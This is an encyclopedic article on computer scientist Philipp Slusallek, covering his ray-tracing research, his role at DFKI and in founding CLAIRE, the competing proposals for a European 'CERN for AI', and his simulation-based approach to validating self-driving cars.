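# Philipp Slusallek's call for a CERN-like European AI research effort

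## Philipp Slusallek, DFKI and the CLAIRE network

Philipp Slusallek (born 1963) is a German computer scientist who works on computer graphics and artificial intelligence. He holds a chair at Saarland University in Saarbrücken and directs the Saarbrücken site of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). He argues that European countries should pool money, computers and researchers in a publicly funded AI effort modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. People who favour such an effort often call it a "CERN for AI", though they differ on what they would build. In 2018 Slusallek and two colleagues, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, founded a network to press for it, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, first known as CLAIRE and now as CAIRNE.

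### Career

Slusallek studied physics in Frankfurt and Tübingen, completing his diploma in 1990. He spent two years in a computer graphics group in Tübingen and then moved to the University of Erlangen, where he received a doctorate in computer science in 1995. According to Saarland University's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Philipp Slusallek*, he also led Erlangen's research group on physically based rendering, the branch of graphics that computes images from the physics of light. He went to Stanford University as a visiting assistant professor in 1998 and came to Saarland University in 1999. According to the curriculum vitae in DFKI's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Philipp Slusallek*, he started there as an associate professor and became a full professor a year later.

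He has kept the Saarland chair ever since. In 2007 and 2008 he was a visiting professor at the research arm of NVIDIA, the American company whose graphics processors now also train most large AI models. He joined DFKI as a scientific director in 2008. A year later he co-founded the Intel Visual Computing Institute at Saarland University, which Intel funded with 12 million dollars, and he directed its research until 2017. He became executive director of DFKI's Saarbrücken site in 2020. He still held that post in July 2026 and also headed the Agents and Simulated Reality research department, according to DFKI's *Managing Directors & Management Board*.

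The German academy of science and engineering, acatech, admitted Slusallek in 2018. He also sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the Commission on AI ethics and policy. In November 2023 Eurographics, the European association for computer graphics, gave him its Gold Medal. It described his work on fast ray tracing as "a definite milestone" and also mentioned his part in CLAIRE.

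### Ray tracing

Ray tracing computes an image by following paths of light. For each pixel, the program sends a ray from a virtual camera into a described scene and finds the first surface that the ray hits. From that point it sends further rays towards each lamp, to check whether something blocks the light, and another onward in a new direction if the surface is shiny or transparent. The program adds up the light it finds along these paths to get the colour of the pixel. The same procedure produces shadows, reflections and refractions. Its drawback is that it takes a lot of computing. An image of only 512 by 384 pixels needs almost 200,000 rays from the camera alone, and the program has to test every ray, including those it sends to check for shadows, against the scene.

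For that reason computer games long relied on rasterization, which projects the triangles that make up a scene onto the screen one after another. It is fast, but it needs separate tricks for shadows and mirrors. In *Interactive Rendering with Coherent Ray Tracing* (2001), Wald and Slusallek, with Carsten Benthin and Markus Wagner, noted that most people in the field thought ray tracing too computationally demanding for interactive use, but that hardly anybody had analysed the question scientifically.

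Their own method relied on the fact that rays through neighbouring pixels mostly travel the same way and hit the same objects (the "coherence" of the title). A program can therefore process these rays together, using instructions that work on several numbers at once, and reuse scene data already in the processor's fast local memory. Wald and colleagues reported that their software could match and even beat high-end graphics hardware on complex scenes. Ray tracing compares better as scenes grow because rasterization has to deal with every triangle, while a ray tracer with a good index of the scene can skip most of them.

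The next step was a dedicated chip. Woop, Schmittler and Slusallek (2005), in *RPU*, described a programmable "ray processing unit" and built a prototype on a single reconfigurable chip running at 66 MHz, a very low speed even then. At 512 by 384 pixels, it drew a scene from a then-current computer game at 7.5 frames a second, with lighting computed in advance, and a conference room without shadows at 5.5. A test scene of balls with shadows and refractions ran at 1.2 frames a second. A talk summary from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics gives a best case of 20 frames a second. None of these speeds was enough for a commercial game, but the prototype showed that the whole method fitted on one chip, and Slusallek thought speed would then rise in step with computing power.

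In August 2018 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the first graphics processor with built-in ray tracing that any company sold. A demonstration that March had still needed a 70,000-dollar computer with four high-performance graphics processors. In Saarland Informatics Campus' *Saarbrücken computer science professor did preparatory work for quantum leap*, the university's press office presents the chip as the realisation of the 2005 paper. The university was writing about its own professor, and the paper's earlier date does not prove that NVIDIA's engineers worked from the Saarbrücken design. However, NVIDIA had given Sven Woop a 25,000-dollar research prize for the 2005 work, and Slusallek said the engineers behind the chip were people he had worked with at the company.

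Slusallek's former doctoral students Woop and Benthin went to Intel and built Embree, a free ray-tracing library that film studios use widely. Ingo Wald, another former student, also worked at Intel for a decade before moving to NVIDIA in 2018. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences gave all three a technical award for Embree in 2021, according to the university's report *Prestigious Sci-Tech Oscar goes to three former computer science PhD students* (Meyer zu Tittingdorf, 2021).

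### From simulated light to AI

A fast renderer can also produce training data. Anyone who trains a vision system on street photographs has to collect them and mark the pedestrians by hand. A renderer starts from a scene description that already contains every pedestrian's position, so each image comes with its labels. The developer can also change the weather, or put a child behind a parked car, without waiting for the situation to occur on a real road. Researchers call such images synthetic data. A system trained on unrealistic images may fail on real ones, so expertise in simulating light accurately is useful to AI.

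In 2003 Slusallek and his students founded inTrace, a company that let car makers view photorealistic versions of a vehicle's interior before anyone built it. By 2021, he told Meyer zu Tittingdorf, his DFKI department was using real-time ray tracing "to generate synthetic sensor data very quickly" for training and validating AI systems. It had also extended the technique from cameras to radar, which matters for self-driving cars. This work led to what he calls digital reality, a simulated world in which developers train and test an autonomous system.

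Slusallek came to AI from physics and simulation, fields that rely heavily on explicit models of the world, and this background explains a good deal about his later positions. The research topics DFKI lists for him include AI "in a broad sense", simulated reality, realistic graphics, high-performance computing and the synthesis of human motion. The list does not include large language models, which have dominated the debate about European AI since 2022. He is a leading specialist in simulation, but he speaks as an experienced research manager on what Europe needs to compete in language models, so his case there has to rest more on its arguments than on his own results.

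### DFKI

DFKI, founded in 1988, is a non-profit public-private partnership. Its *Company Profile* describes its work as application-oriented basic research. Staff develop prototypes and patentable methods, often with firms. The main sites are in Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen, Lower Saxony and Darmstadt. In early 2026, about 960 researchers and administrators and 600 graduate students worked at DFKI on more than 560 projects.

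DFKI is legally a limited company. According to a leaflet version of DFKI's *Company Profile*, its shareholders are companies, three universities and the Fraunhofer Society, a large German organisation for applied research. The companies include Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Intel and SAP. Governments own no shares, but representatives of the federal research ministry and five German states held six of the 38 seats on the supervisory board in August 2026, while companies held 27.

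Most of the public influence comes through grants. DFKI receives no institutional base funding, so it must win its money project by project. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) lists public grants for 2025 totalling about 71 million euros, including roughly 25.5 million from the research ministry and 8.6 million from the European Commission.

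The same entry names Slusallek as one of seven people who represent DFKI's interests to politicians. The institute reported spending no more than 20,000 euros on this work that year, so this is not a large lobbying operation. Still, he has an institutional interest when he asks governments for more AI research money. He also warns about Europe's dependence on American technology firms, several of which partly own DFKI. Neither fact counts against his arguments as such, but both are relevant to weighing them.

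### CERN as a model

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, when physicists on the continent were losing ground to better-equipped American laboratories. Each member state pays a yearly contribution based on its national income. Together, the members build and run machines that none could reasonably afford alone, above all the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in a ring-shaped tunnel 27 kilometres long. Most of the physicists who use the collider are employed by universities and institutes elsewhere. They help build the detectors and share the data. CERN's founding convention prohibits work for military purposes and requires the organisation to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

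CERN appeals to advocates of a European AI effort because it is the standard example of European states catching up with the United States in an expensive science by funding it together.

### The founding of CLAIRE

CLAIRE's *About* names two political events in the spring of 2018 as prompts for the initiative. On 10 April, 25 European countries signed a letter of intent to strengthen AI research and cooperate on it, and on 25 April the European Commission published a preliminary AI strategy. Hoos was then professor of machine learning at Leiden University in the Netherlands, and Irgens was vice rector of Oslo Metropolitan University. Together with Slusallek they published a vision document on 18 June 2018 and invited others to sign it. The founders did most of the early work themselves, unpaid, with help from their home institutions.

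CLAIRE called for a network of AI laboratories across Europe with a large central facility, and for "brand recognition" like CERN's. Its documents represent the views of three founders and a long list of signatories, so a statement in them is not necessarily Slusallek's own opinion, even though he helped shape them.

Accounts of the number of signatories differ mainly because they count at different times. CLAIRE gives 600 senior researchers and "key stakeholders" at the launch. Wikipedia's *Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe* gives "over 550" and describes them all as AI experts. The two figures are close enough to refer to the same initial list, and CLAIRE is the more direct source. After the launch, anyone could sign online, and the total grew quickly. DFKI's *Scientists From All Across Europe Meet to Strengthen Europe's Global Position*, a press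 release for a symposium in Brussels on 7 September, put it at more than 2,000. The symposium took place 81 days after the launch, so this total is consistent with another published figure of over 2,100 within ninety days.

| Date | Individual supporters | Of these, AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 18 June 2018 | 600 | no separate count |
| Early September 2018 | over 2,000 | over 1,100 |
| June 2020 | 3,510 | 2,040 |

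The figures for 2020 come from CLAIRE, which defines an expert as somebody with a doctorate in AI or equivalent expertise. By that definition, a little over half of the supporters were experts at both later dates. The others came from industry, administration and neighbouring fields. CLAIRE has also maintained that its supporters represent the vast majority of Europe's AI community, but the signatures cannot establish this. Supporters gave up nothing by signing and did not commit to a particular budget or design, so the list is good evidence that many researchers were sympathetic but weak evidence that they agreed on a plan.

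Nine European governments sent official letters backing CLAIRE's vision, as did the European Space Agency and more than 30 scientific associations. Such letters do not commit a government to pay, whereas CERN's members pay under a treaty. CLAIRE became a legal entity on 31 January 2020, as an international non-profit association under Belgian law with its headquarters in The Hague. It represents its members, brings research groups together and takes part in EU-funded projects. CLAIRE later counted more than 500 research groups and institutions in its research network, with some 27,000 employees between them. Those employees work for the member institutions, and CLAIRE itself has never had a laboratory of that size.

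### ELLIS and the change of name

In April 2018, before CLAIRE made its call, a group of machine-learning researchers published a similar one, an open letter proposing a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS). Machine learning is the part of AI in which programs improve from data, and nearly all of AI's recent commercial successes rely on it. ELLIS grew into a network of research units at existing universities and institutes, with a joint doctoral programme. CLAIRE acknowledges the ELLIS letter as an inspiration and lists ELLIS among the organisations it is regularly in contact with.

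The two networks differ mainly in scope. In its slogan, CLAIRE promises excellence "across all of AI", and its advisory groups covered planning, knowledge representation, automated reasoning and robotics alongside machine learning. This broader scope suited Slusallek, whose work combines learned and hand-made models. But the overlap between the networks complicated matters for European governments that wanted to back a single flagship for AI research, because two groups of eminent scientists were now asking for one.

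The association used the name CLAIRE for about five years, then faced a legal challenge because someone else held a trademark on the acronym. On its lawyers' advice, it changed the acronym to CAIRNE, pronounced "kern". Its full legal name and mission stayed the same.

According to CLAIRE's *Board of Directors*, Slusallek served on the association's board as vice-chair and director of strategy, with Hoos as chair and Irgens as the other vice-chair. He may still have a seat in late 2026, but the evidence is out of date. The list predates the association's change of name to CAIRNE. His DFKI profile still called him CLAIRE's director of strategy in October 2025, but it used the old name and, in one place, listed him as still running research at the Intel institute, a job he left in 2017. A 2024 biography for the conference SIGGRAPH Asia describes him as a co-founder and mentions no current post.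 His role as a founder is beyond doubt, and his DFKI posts are current.

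## The case for a CERN for AI

People have used the phrase "CERN for AI" for a worldwide research mission, a European network with a central campus, a British national laboratory and a giant supercomputer. In Slusallek's European version, researchers from many countries would agree on common goals, work on a shared platform with large computers, and publish results that companies could use. These core elements have changed little since 2018, but the sums under discussion are now much larger.

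### Where the idea came from

Slusallek dates the proposal to the OECD's first AI conference in 2017. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held the conference in Paris on 26 and 27 October, according to *AI*, its summary of the discussions.

By then Gary Marcus, an American psychologist and AI entrepreneur, had made the proposal twice. In June 2017 he told a United Nations summit in Geneva that AI needed an institution like CERN (Kenny, 2017, *Panellists At UN*). Robert Opp of the World Food Programme asked who would pay. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the institution would not need immense spending on equipment, and Marcus agreed.

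In a New York Times article of 29 July, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, Marcus argued that a machine that can really read has to parse sentences, connect them with other knowledge and infer what the writer left out. He considered each of these a lifetime's work for a university laboratory. Companies had the resources, he argued, but spent them on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. He therefore wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, with the results as a public good.

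Marcus proposed the idea more than four months before Slusallek. Slusallek may well have come up with it independently, and he does not say who raised it at the OECD. He contributed a European version of the proposal and, with Hoos and Irgens, set up an organisation to campaign for it.

### Slusallek's proposal and the Humane AI flagship

Slusallek published "Artificial Intelligence and Digital Reality: Do we need a CERN for AI?" on the OECD's Forum website on 8 January 2018, according to CLAIRE's reading list *CERN for AI*. He complained that research groups worked in isolation, each with its own methods, infrastructure and datasets, and that no common platform connected them. He called for an open, flexible platform with "full transparency, including open data where possible" (quoted in Hill, 2018, *Why we need a CERN for AI*).

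Slusallek gave a talk under the same title in Japan that February. His slides, *Artificial Intelligence & Digital Reality*, show how the policy idea grew out of his work on simulation. Training a self-driving car in a simulated world requires models of streets, materials, weather and pedestrian movement. Slusallek suggested that each academic partner concentrate on one of these partial models and that a shared platform combine them. He thought much of AI had the same structure, because a system must learn both a model of the world and how to act well in it.

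Slusallek wanted a CERN for AI to speed up the development and use of AI for the benefit of all people and the environment. It would also improve our understanding of the world, exchange results with industry and discuss AI's consequences. He named CERN and the Human Genome Project as precedents. In the genome project, laboratories in several countries divided up the work of sequencing human DNA and pooled the data.

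In the slides, Slusallek also equated the CERN for AI with a planned EU project, "Humane AI", budgeted at 100 million euros a year for ten years. The annual amount was more than twice DFKI's 2017 budget, which he put at 44 million euros. The money was to come from the EU's "flagship" scheme, which already supported billion-euro programmes on graphene, the human brain and quantum technologies.

The consortium, led by DFKI, submitted one of the six proposals that reached the final out of 33. During the selection, the European Commission decided to launch no more flagships. Kurt Vandenberghe, a policy director at the Commission, told Chemistry World that member states wanted a simpler funding system without the existing "acronym soup". The finalists received money to write detailed plans. According to DFKI's *HumanE AI* (2019), the consortium, which now spelled its name HumanE AI, received 1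 million euros for one year. This was a thousandth of the original sum. The consortium had 35 partners.

In the presentation *Horizon Europe*, Buggenhout (2020), the head of the Commission's flagships unit, described the finalists' work only as input to planning the EU's next research programme. A successor network, HumanE AI Net, did win EU funding. It worked largely through "micro projects", in which two or more partners cooperated, typically for one to four months. The EU's research database CORDIS lists nearly 70 of them, with 82 publications. The output is respectable, but the format is close to the opposite of what Slusallek had asked for.

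The Commission ended the whole scheme, so the episode is not evidence that Humane AI was a bad project. But it does show that such a plan is vulnerable when, unlike CERN, it has no treaty to protect it and its funding depends on a programme that officials can redesign every seven years.

### CLAIRE's network and hub

In June 2018, Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek set out the first detailed design in *A European Vision for AI*. Existing and new laboratories would form a network and jointly decide which fundamental questions to tackle. Some would become centres of excellence and support the other members in their region. A new central facility, the CLAIRE Hub, would have a large data and computer centre, robotics laboratories, test sites for uses such as transport and farming, and a staff of programmers and technicians.

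The hub would have no permanent scientific staff. Researchers would come for limited periods, much as they do at Dagstuhl, a residential centre for computer science meetings in Saarland. The founders also wanted established researchers to receive much of their funding based on their track record, citing a German scheme that awards up to 1.25 million euros on a five-page proposal.

They acknowledged that their design differed from CERN. It would be more distributed, because AI had less need for a single experimental facility, and it would work much more closely with industry. They deliberately left the financing open, but in a companion leaflet CLAIRE suggested roughly ten times the funding of a flagship, for at least ten years, with contributions from the EU, national governments and industry. That works out at some 10 billion euros, or up to a billion a year, which CLAIRE compared to CERN's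 funding.

### Later versions

The phrase "CERN for AI" spread in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a subject for heads of government. In April, the founder of an organisation that had built a dataset for image generators called for a supercomputer funded by the world's governments, in an interview with Smith (2023), *Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI*. In June, Tony Blair and William Hague used the phrase for a proposed British national laboratory, according to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* (2023). Eight days later, the Financial Times printed a letter headed "Talk of a Cern for AI is just rhetoric — don't be fooled". CLAIRE put the letter on its reading list, and CLAIRE's leaders have since made much the same complaint about the European Commission.

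The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. Its 2025 blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, aims to build AI systems that people can trust. CFG estimates the cost at 30 to 35 billion euros over the first three years. An earlier CFG report recommended a single site for researchers and one to five separate computing sites, with partnerships open to like-minded countries outside the EU.

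Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, criticised previous proposals for focusing narrowly on the use of AI in science and academia. The criticism is only partly fair to CLAIRE, which wanted applications in health, transport and manufacturing from the start. But CLAIRE designed an institution for researchers across all of AI, whereas CFG proposes one that builds advanced models itself.

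### Are small projects the problem?

Slusallek restated his argument in "CERN for AI!", an essay in the Context section of a magazine from IPAI, an AI innovation centre in Heilbronn. The issue came out after the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It probably appeared that autumn, since companies had six months to stop prohibited uses, according to another article in the same magazine.

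In the essay, he cites the European Court of Auditors for the claim that Europe is further behind in AI than it was five or six years earlier. He attributes this to "numerous small, incremental projects" with no common strategic objective. He had made this complaint before, describing the field's results as "largely islands" in the 2018 talk and again in *Digital Reality* (Slusallek, 2021).

HumanE AI Net's micro projects suggest that he is right about how the EU spends its research money. It is harder to say whether this is why Europe fell behind. CFG's blueprint, drawing on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, also lists fragmented markets and an underdeveloped venture capital sector. A research centre could help with scattered investment, but European start-ups would still face the other two problems.

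Marcus's 2017 article allows an unusually clear test of the premise that some problems are too big for any one laboratory, because he named a specific problem, building machines that can read. He was right that university groups were too small to solve it, but wrong to expect so little of companies. OpenAI, which he described as tiny, with about 50 staff, went on with Google and others to build language models that summarise, translate and answer questions about almost any text. They did it mainly by scaling up neural networks, the approach that Marcus thought needed a new paradigm beside it.

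This supports Slusallek's argument for concentration. In 2023 Hoos and Irgens likewise attributed the American companies' success to large teams, vast computing resources and huge amounts of data, directed at clear objectives. But it also weakens the claim that only a public body can do such work, and it shows a risk of central planning. A European centre founded in 2018 would have had to choose its objectives before anyone knew that scaling would work so well. With a mandate to cover "all of AI", it could easily have spread its money across the field and missed the main development. Funding many small projects is wasteful, but it offers some protection against a wrong choice by central planners.

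### Does AI have a collider?

CERN's members share the Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2008 and which CERN intends to keep running, with upgrades, into the 2040s. AI processors become outdated much faster because manufacturers release a better generation every year or two. If a centre bought 10 billion euros' worth of computers and replaced them every five years, replacement alone would cost 2 billion euros a year, twice the annual budget that CLAIRE had in mind in 2018.

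Holger Hoos answered part of this objection in Scholl's interview *We need a CERN for AI in Europe*. He wants a large European computer at the top, smaller ones in individual countries and further capacity at each research site. He also thinks the accelerator is only half of what makes CERN work, and that the other half is having people in one place, where they exchange ideas more easily. Operators could replace the machines in Hoos's tiered system a few at a time. The system would need reliable yearly income even more than CERN does.

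Rising costs have strengthened one part of the analogy. Physicists built CERN together mainly because they needed immense equipment, which Russell and Marcus said in 2017 an AI centre would not need. Training a leading model now takes computers that no university can afford alone, so the same reason for collaborating applies to AI.

The other difference from CERN has become more serious. No company is racing physicists to find new particles, whereas a public AI centre would start years behind several rich firms. Slusallek's second precedent, the Human Genome Project, is a more useful comparison than CERN here because it had a commercial rival, Celera. The project kept its data open and finished level with Celera, but it had about 3 billion dollars to Celera's 300 million or so. In AI, the companies have the advantage in money, and by a far larger factor.

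### Keeping researchers in Europe

Slusallek argues that young researchers leave for exciting projects at Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and that small European grants cannot compete. A central laboratory could draw the same people away from Toulouse or Kaiserslautern instead. CLAIRE meant to prevent this by banning permanent scientific staff. Visitors would take what they had learned back to their home laboratories.

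Hoos told Scholl that his group had enough money but struggled to recruit people, and that industry offered good data, large computers and many excellent colleagues, as well as higher salaries. The hub could offer the data, computers and colleagues, but only during a visit. A postdoctoral researcher who returns from six months there to a fixed-term contract and a modest local computer has the same reasons to leave as before. CFG's single talent hub would be better at keeping such a person, and therefore a greater threat to regional groups. Neither organisation has shown how large either effect would be.

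### Open results and industry

Slusallek wants open results and also a centre that makes European industry more competitive. These aims can conflict, because anyone can use a published method, and the firms best placed to exploit it are those with the most computing power, which are mostly American or Chinese. Hoos and Irgens often mention that the World Wide Web was invented at CERN. The Web is a good example of public research benefiting everyone, but American companies built most of the largest businesses on it.

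Giving everyone access to the results was not a problem in 2018, when Slusallek's stated mission was to benefit all humans, but it is one in the IPAI essay, where he puts more weight on catching up with the United States and China. His answer is a "push-and-pull" model, in which research and industry set goals together through close, permanent links like those he sees at DFKI and IPAI. Firms that help choose the problems and know the researchers can apply the results sooner, even if everyone can read them. That is plausible for carmakers and machine builders, whose own data and products are hard to copy, but much less plausible for general-purpose language models.

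The founders' texts also differ on how involved industry should be. In its 2018 leaflet, CLAIRE counted on industry for part of the budget, and Slusallek hopes that substantial public funding will attract companies. More recently, Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, listed purely public funding and independence from industry among the reasons for CERN's success.

### How much money would be enough?

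Public research budgets look small compared with what AI companies now spend. The table compares the main proposals with the EU's current plan and the commitments of one American company, Anthropic.

| Plan or commitment | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humane AI flagship, 2018 | €1 billion | 10 years | €100 million |
| CLAIRE's estimate, 2018 | about €10 billion | at least 10 years | up to €1 billion |
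| CFG's plan, 2025 | €30–35 billion | 3 years | €10–12 billion |
| EU gigafactories, November 2026 | about €30 billion | not specified | not specified |
| Anthropic's future spending commitments, November 2026 | about $895 billion | not specified | not specified |

Anthropic's figure comes from a securities filing that Fortune described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). It is more than twenty times the cost of CFG's first three years and several hundred times that of the whole Humane AI flagship. The totals are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic's commitments are mostly for computing and infrastructure, and much of that capacity will serve paying customers. A research centre does not have to serve customers, and it can train fewer and smaller models and leave products to others.

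Even with a generous allowance for this, 100 million euros a year could not pay for a competitor to the leading laboratories in 2026. It could pay for good research on topics that companies neglect, including the simulation and validation work that Slusallek knows best. CFG's budget might produce models not too far behind the best, if Europe kept paying after the third year. Slusallek gives no figure in the IPAI essay, only "substantial funding", so it is unclear which of these two institutions he now wants.

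### What the EU has done

In July 2024, while seeking a second term as Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council. CFG's *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment* quotes her pledge that Europe would "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". Slusallek welcomed the pledge in his essay and urged researchers and industry to act before the idea failed again. The pledge shared his proposal's central idea of pooling resources, but it included no site, treaty or budget.

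The Commission took up the idea as RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, and launched a pilot in November 2025. RAISE has the common research purpose that Slusallek finds lacking in European science. CFG argued in a submission on its design that RAISE should become a central home for talent and be institutionally independent. Hoos and Irgens are harsher about the wider AI-for-science programme, which they regard as largely a bundle of calls for proposals under the EU's ordinary research budget. If they are right, the programme has the same weakness that ended Humane AI, since the Commission can change the terms with the next budget.

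The gigafactories are very large computing centres for training and running advanced models, and the Commission has described them as "akin to a CERN for AI". Von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven, for about 30 billion euros (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, November 2026). That is a little over 4 billion each. They would supply the computing power that Slusallek's plan needs, on a scale far beyond anything he costed in 2018, and they would serve industry. But a computing centre does not provide a research agenda or bring a scientific community together, and these would be spread across seven sites rather than gathered at one.

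Hoos and Irgens measure these schemes against six features of CERN:

- a founding treaty between governments
- independence from companies, single countries and the Commission
- a governing council with one scientific and one political delegate per member
- large, stable, long-term funding
- physical concentration in one place
- a flow of researchers who come from all over Europe and return home

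They conclude that neither the gigafactories nor the science programme resembles CERN. They are plainly right about the treaty and independence. Their argument is weaker on concentration, because the founders described the 2018 design as "distributed", though it did have one central campus.

An EU scheme could in principle deliver much of what Slusallek wants without copying CERN's structure. RAISE and the gigafactories together include a research programme and computers. They would come close to his proposal if one body with its own long-term budget set the scientific goals and controlled a fixed share of the computing time. Hoos and Irgens have stopped expecting this from the Commission and want a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to found the centre. The nine governments that wrote letters supporting CLAIRE would be natural first candidates for such a coalition.

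## Trustworthy AI: simulation, explicit knowledge and certification

Slusallek wants European research to produce AI that people can trust. Such trust involves three ideas that need different kinds of evidence. The first, human-centred AI, is about purpose. For the Humane AI project, he wanted systems that enhance human abilities instead of replacing them, and that empower people instead of telling them what to do. The second is a checkable guarantee, a statement about behaviour that others can test or prove, such as that a car will brake for a pedestrian at up to 50 km/h on a dry road. The third is certification, in which an examiner reviews the evidence for such a statement and issues a certificate.

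A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. Software that marks school essays might do exactly what its developers specified and still replace the teachers it should have helped.

When DFKI opened CERTAIN, its centre for trusted AI, Slusallek said, "Only on the basis of guarantees can we meaningfully discuss its ethics" (quoted in DFKI's *CERTAIN* (2023)). He has a point, because it is hard to judge a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. But a guarantee shows only that a system meets its specification. People still have to decide whether the specification is good, and they can do that before anyone writes the software.

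### Digital reality

Slusallek seeks guarantees mainly through simulation. In the slides for his 2018 talk, *Artificial Intelligence & Digital Reality*, he started from Go. Google DeepMind had just published a program that learned the game using only the rules, a neural network and simulated games. Nobody has a complete set of rules for a street, so developers have to learn the rules before they can simulate it. They also have very few recordings of dangerous situations, which are rare by definition.

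His answer was to train and test the car in a digital reality. His example was a child in front of a car:

1. Developers build partial models of the world, covering geometry, materials, motion, behaviour and the environment. For the child, they need a body shape, the way clothes reflect light, a running style and some account of when children run into the road.
2. They combine the partial models into a scenario, which the slides label "kid in front of the car".
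3. They turn the scenario into many concrete cases by varying its parameters. Slusallek also suggested genetic programming, a search method that keeps changing the most promising candidates.
4. A renderer computes what the car's sensors would record in each case, which gives labelled synthetic data.
5. The driving software trains on these data, and developers test it in the simulated world.
6. They compare the results with real driving, correct or add models where the two disagree, and repeat the process.

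The third step matters because small changes can decide the outcome. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h when the child steps out 20 metres ahead. If it reacts in 0.5 seconds and then slows by 8 metres per second every second, it travels about 7 metres before braking and 12 while braking, and stops about a metre short of the child. With a reaction time of 0.6 seconds, it needs 20.4 metres and hits the child. Five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 versions of this scene, far more than anyone could stage with a dummy on a test track.

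### The Virtual TÜV and the REACT project

In Germany, organisations called TÜV inspect cars. Slusallek proposed a "Virtual TÜV" that would inspect self-driving software in digital reality, using standard scenarios that an examiner could repeat exactly. He listed it as an unsolved challenge and gave no pass mark or procedure. He also left open whether it should cover other autonomous systems.

The slides use a 2016 test of automatic emergency brakes by the German motoring club ADAC as a starting point. The results were unsatisfactory. The systems had trouble at night, at certain speeds and with moving legs, though at least some cars coped even with difficult cases. Slusallek thought a fairly simple simulation could make such tests easier and broader.

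REACT, a DFKI project funded by the German research ministry, dealt with pedestrians in critical situations. Its researchers set out to model how people move and decide, and to generate and evaluate dangerous scenes automatically. They also aimed to recognise from small movements whether a pedestrian is about to cross. People are good at this kind of judgement, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that viewers can learn a lot about a walker from a few moving points of light. The slides describe REACT's aims but report no results, such as a drop in the number of pedestrians that a car failed to detect, so they do not yet show that the plan makes cars safer.

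### How many miles would a road test need?

The statistical case for simulation is strong. Suppose a car has the same small probability F of a fatal failure in every mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To rule out a given F with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough miles to bring this probability down to 5%:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

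The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small F, ln(1 − F) is about −F. Conversely, n miles without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n for the failure rate.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles.

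Measuring the death rate is harder still. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that.

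These calculations do not prove that simulation is the only alternative. In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a company would have to put those cars on the road before it had the safety evidence.

### Errors in the models

Simulated miles are easy to produce, but they are evidence only about the simulated world. In the example above, the car stopped a metre short of the child because the simulated road had good grip. If the real road is wet and the car slows by only 6 metres per second every second, it needs 23 metres to stop and hits the child, even though the examiner would have passed it.

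More runs do not remove this kind of error. Suppose the car passes n simulated encounters without a collision and the simulation draws its cases in realistic proportions. The upper limit for the failure rate in the simulation is again 3/n. If ε is the share of real encounters in which the car would pass in simulation but fail on the road, the upper limit for the real failure rate is about 3/n + ε. Three billion runs without a collision bring 3/n down to one in a billion, but if ε is one in a million, the real failure rate could still be about a thousand times higher than that simulated limit.

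Measuring ε directly would take large numbers of real encounters, which is the problem simulation was meant to solve. Slusallek's use of separate partial models partly avoids this problem. Engineers can measure tyre grip on a track and the reflectance of a coat in a laboratory, without waiting for an accident, and then correct the model that is wrong. Human behaviour is harder to check this way, since it would be unethical to make children run in front of cars. Models that are accurate separately may also still produce errors when combined.

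Another weakness of the 2018 design is that it uses the same digital reality for training and validation, so the software may learn to exploit a flaw in the simulated world that the test does not detect. A credible Virtual TÜV would need some models and scenarios that the developer had never seen. This is a good reason for an independent public body to run it, and a more specific one than the general appeal to CERN.

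### Waymo's driverless cars

The largest practical test comes from Waymo, the American robotaxi company that shares a parent company with Google. According to Waymo's safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% lower, with about 3 instead of the expected 58.

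The company produced these figures itself, but it uses crash reports it must file with the American road safety regulator, and it publishes the data. It adjusts the figures for human drivers to reflect the districts where its cars drive and to account for injury crashes that people never report to the police. The comparison excludes freeways, and the cars operate where there is little or no snow.

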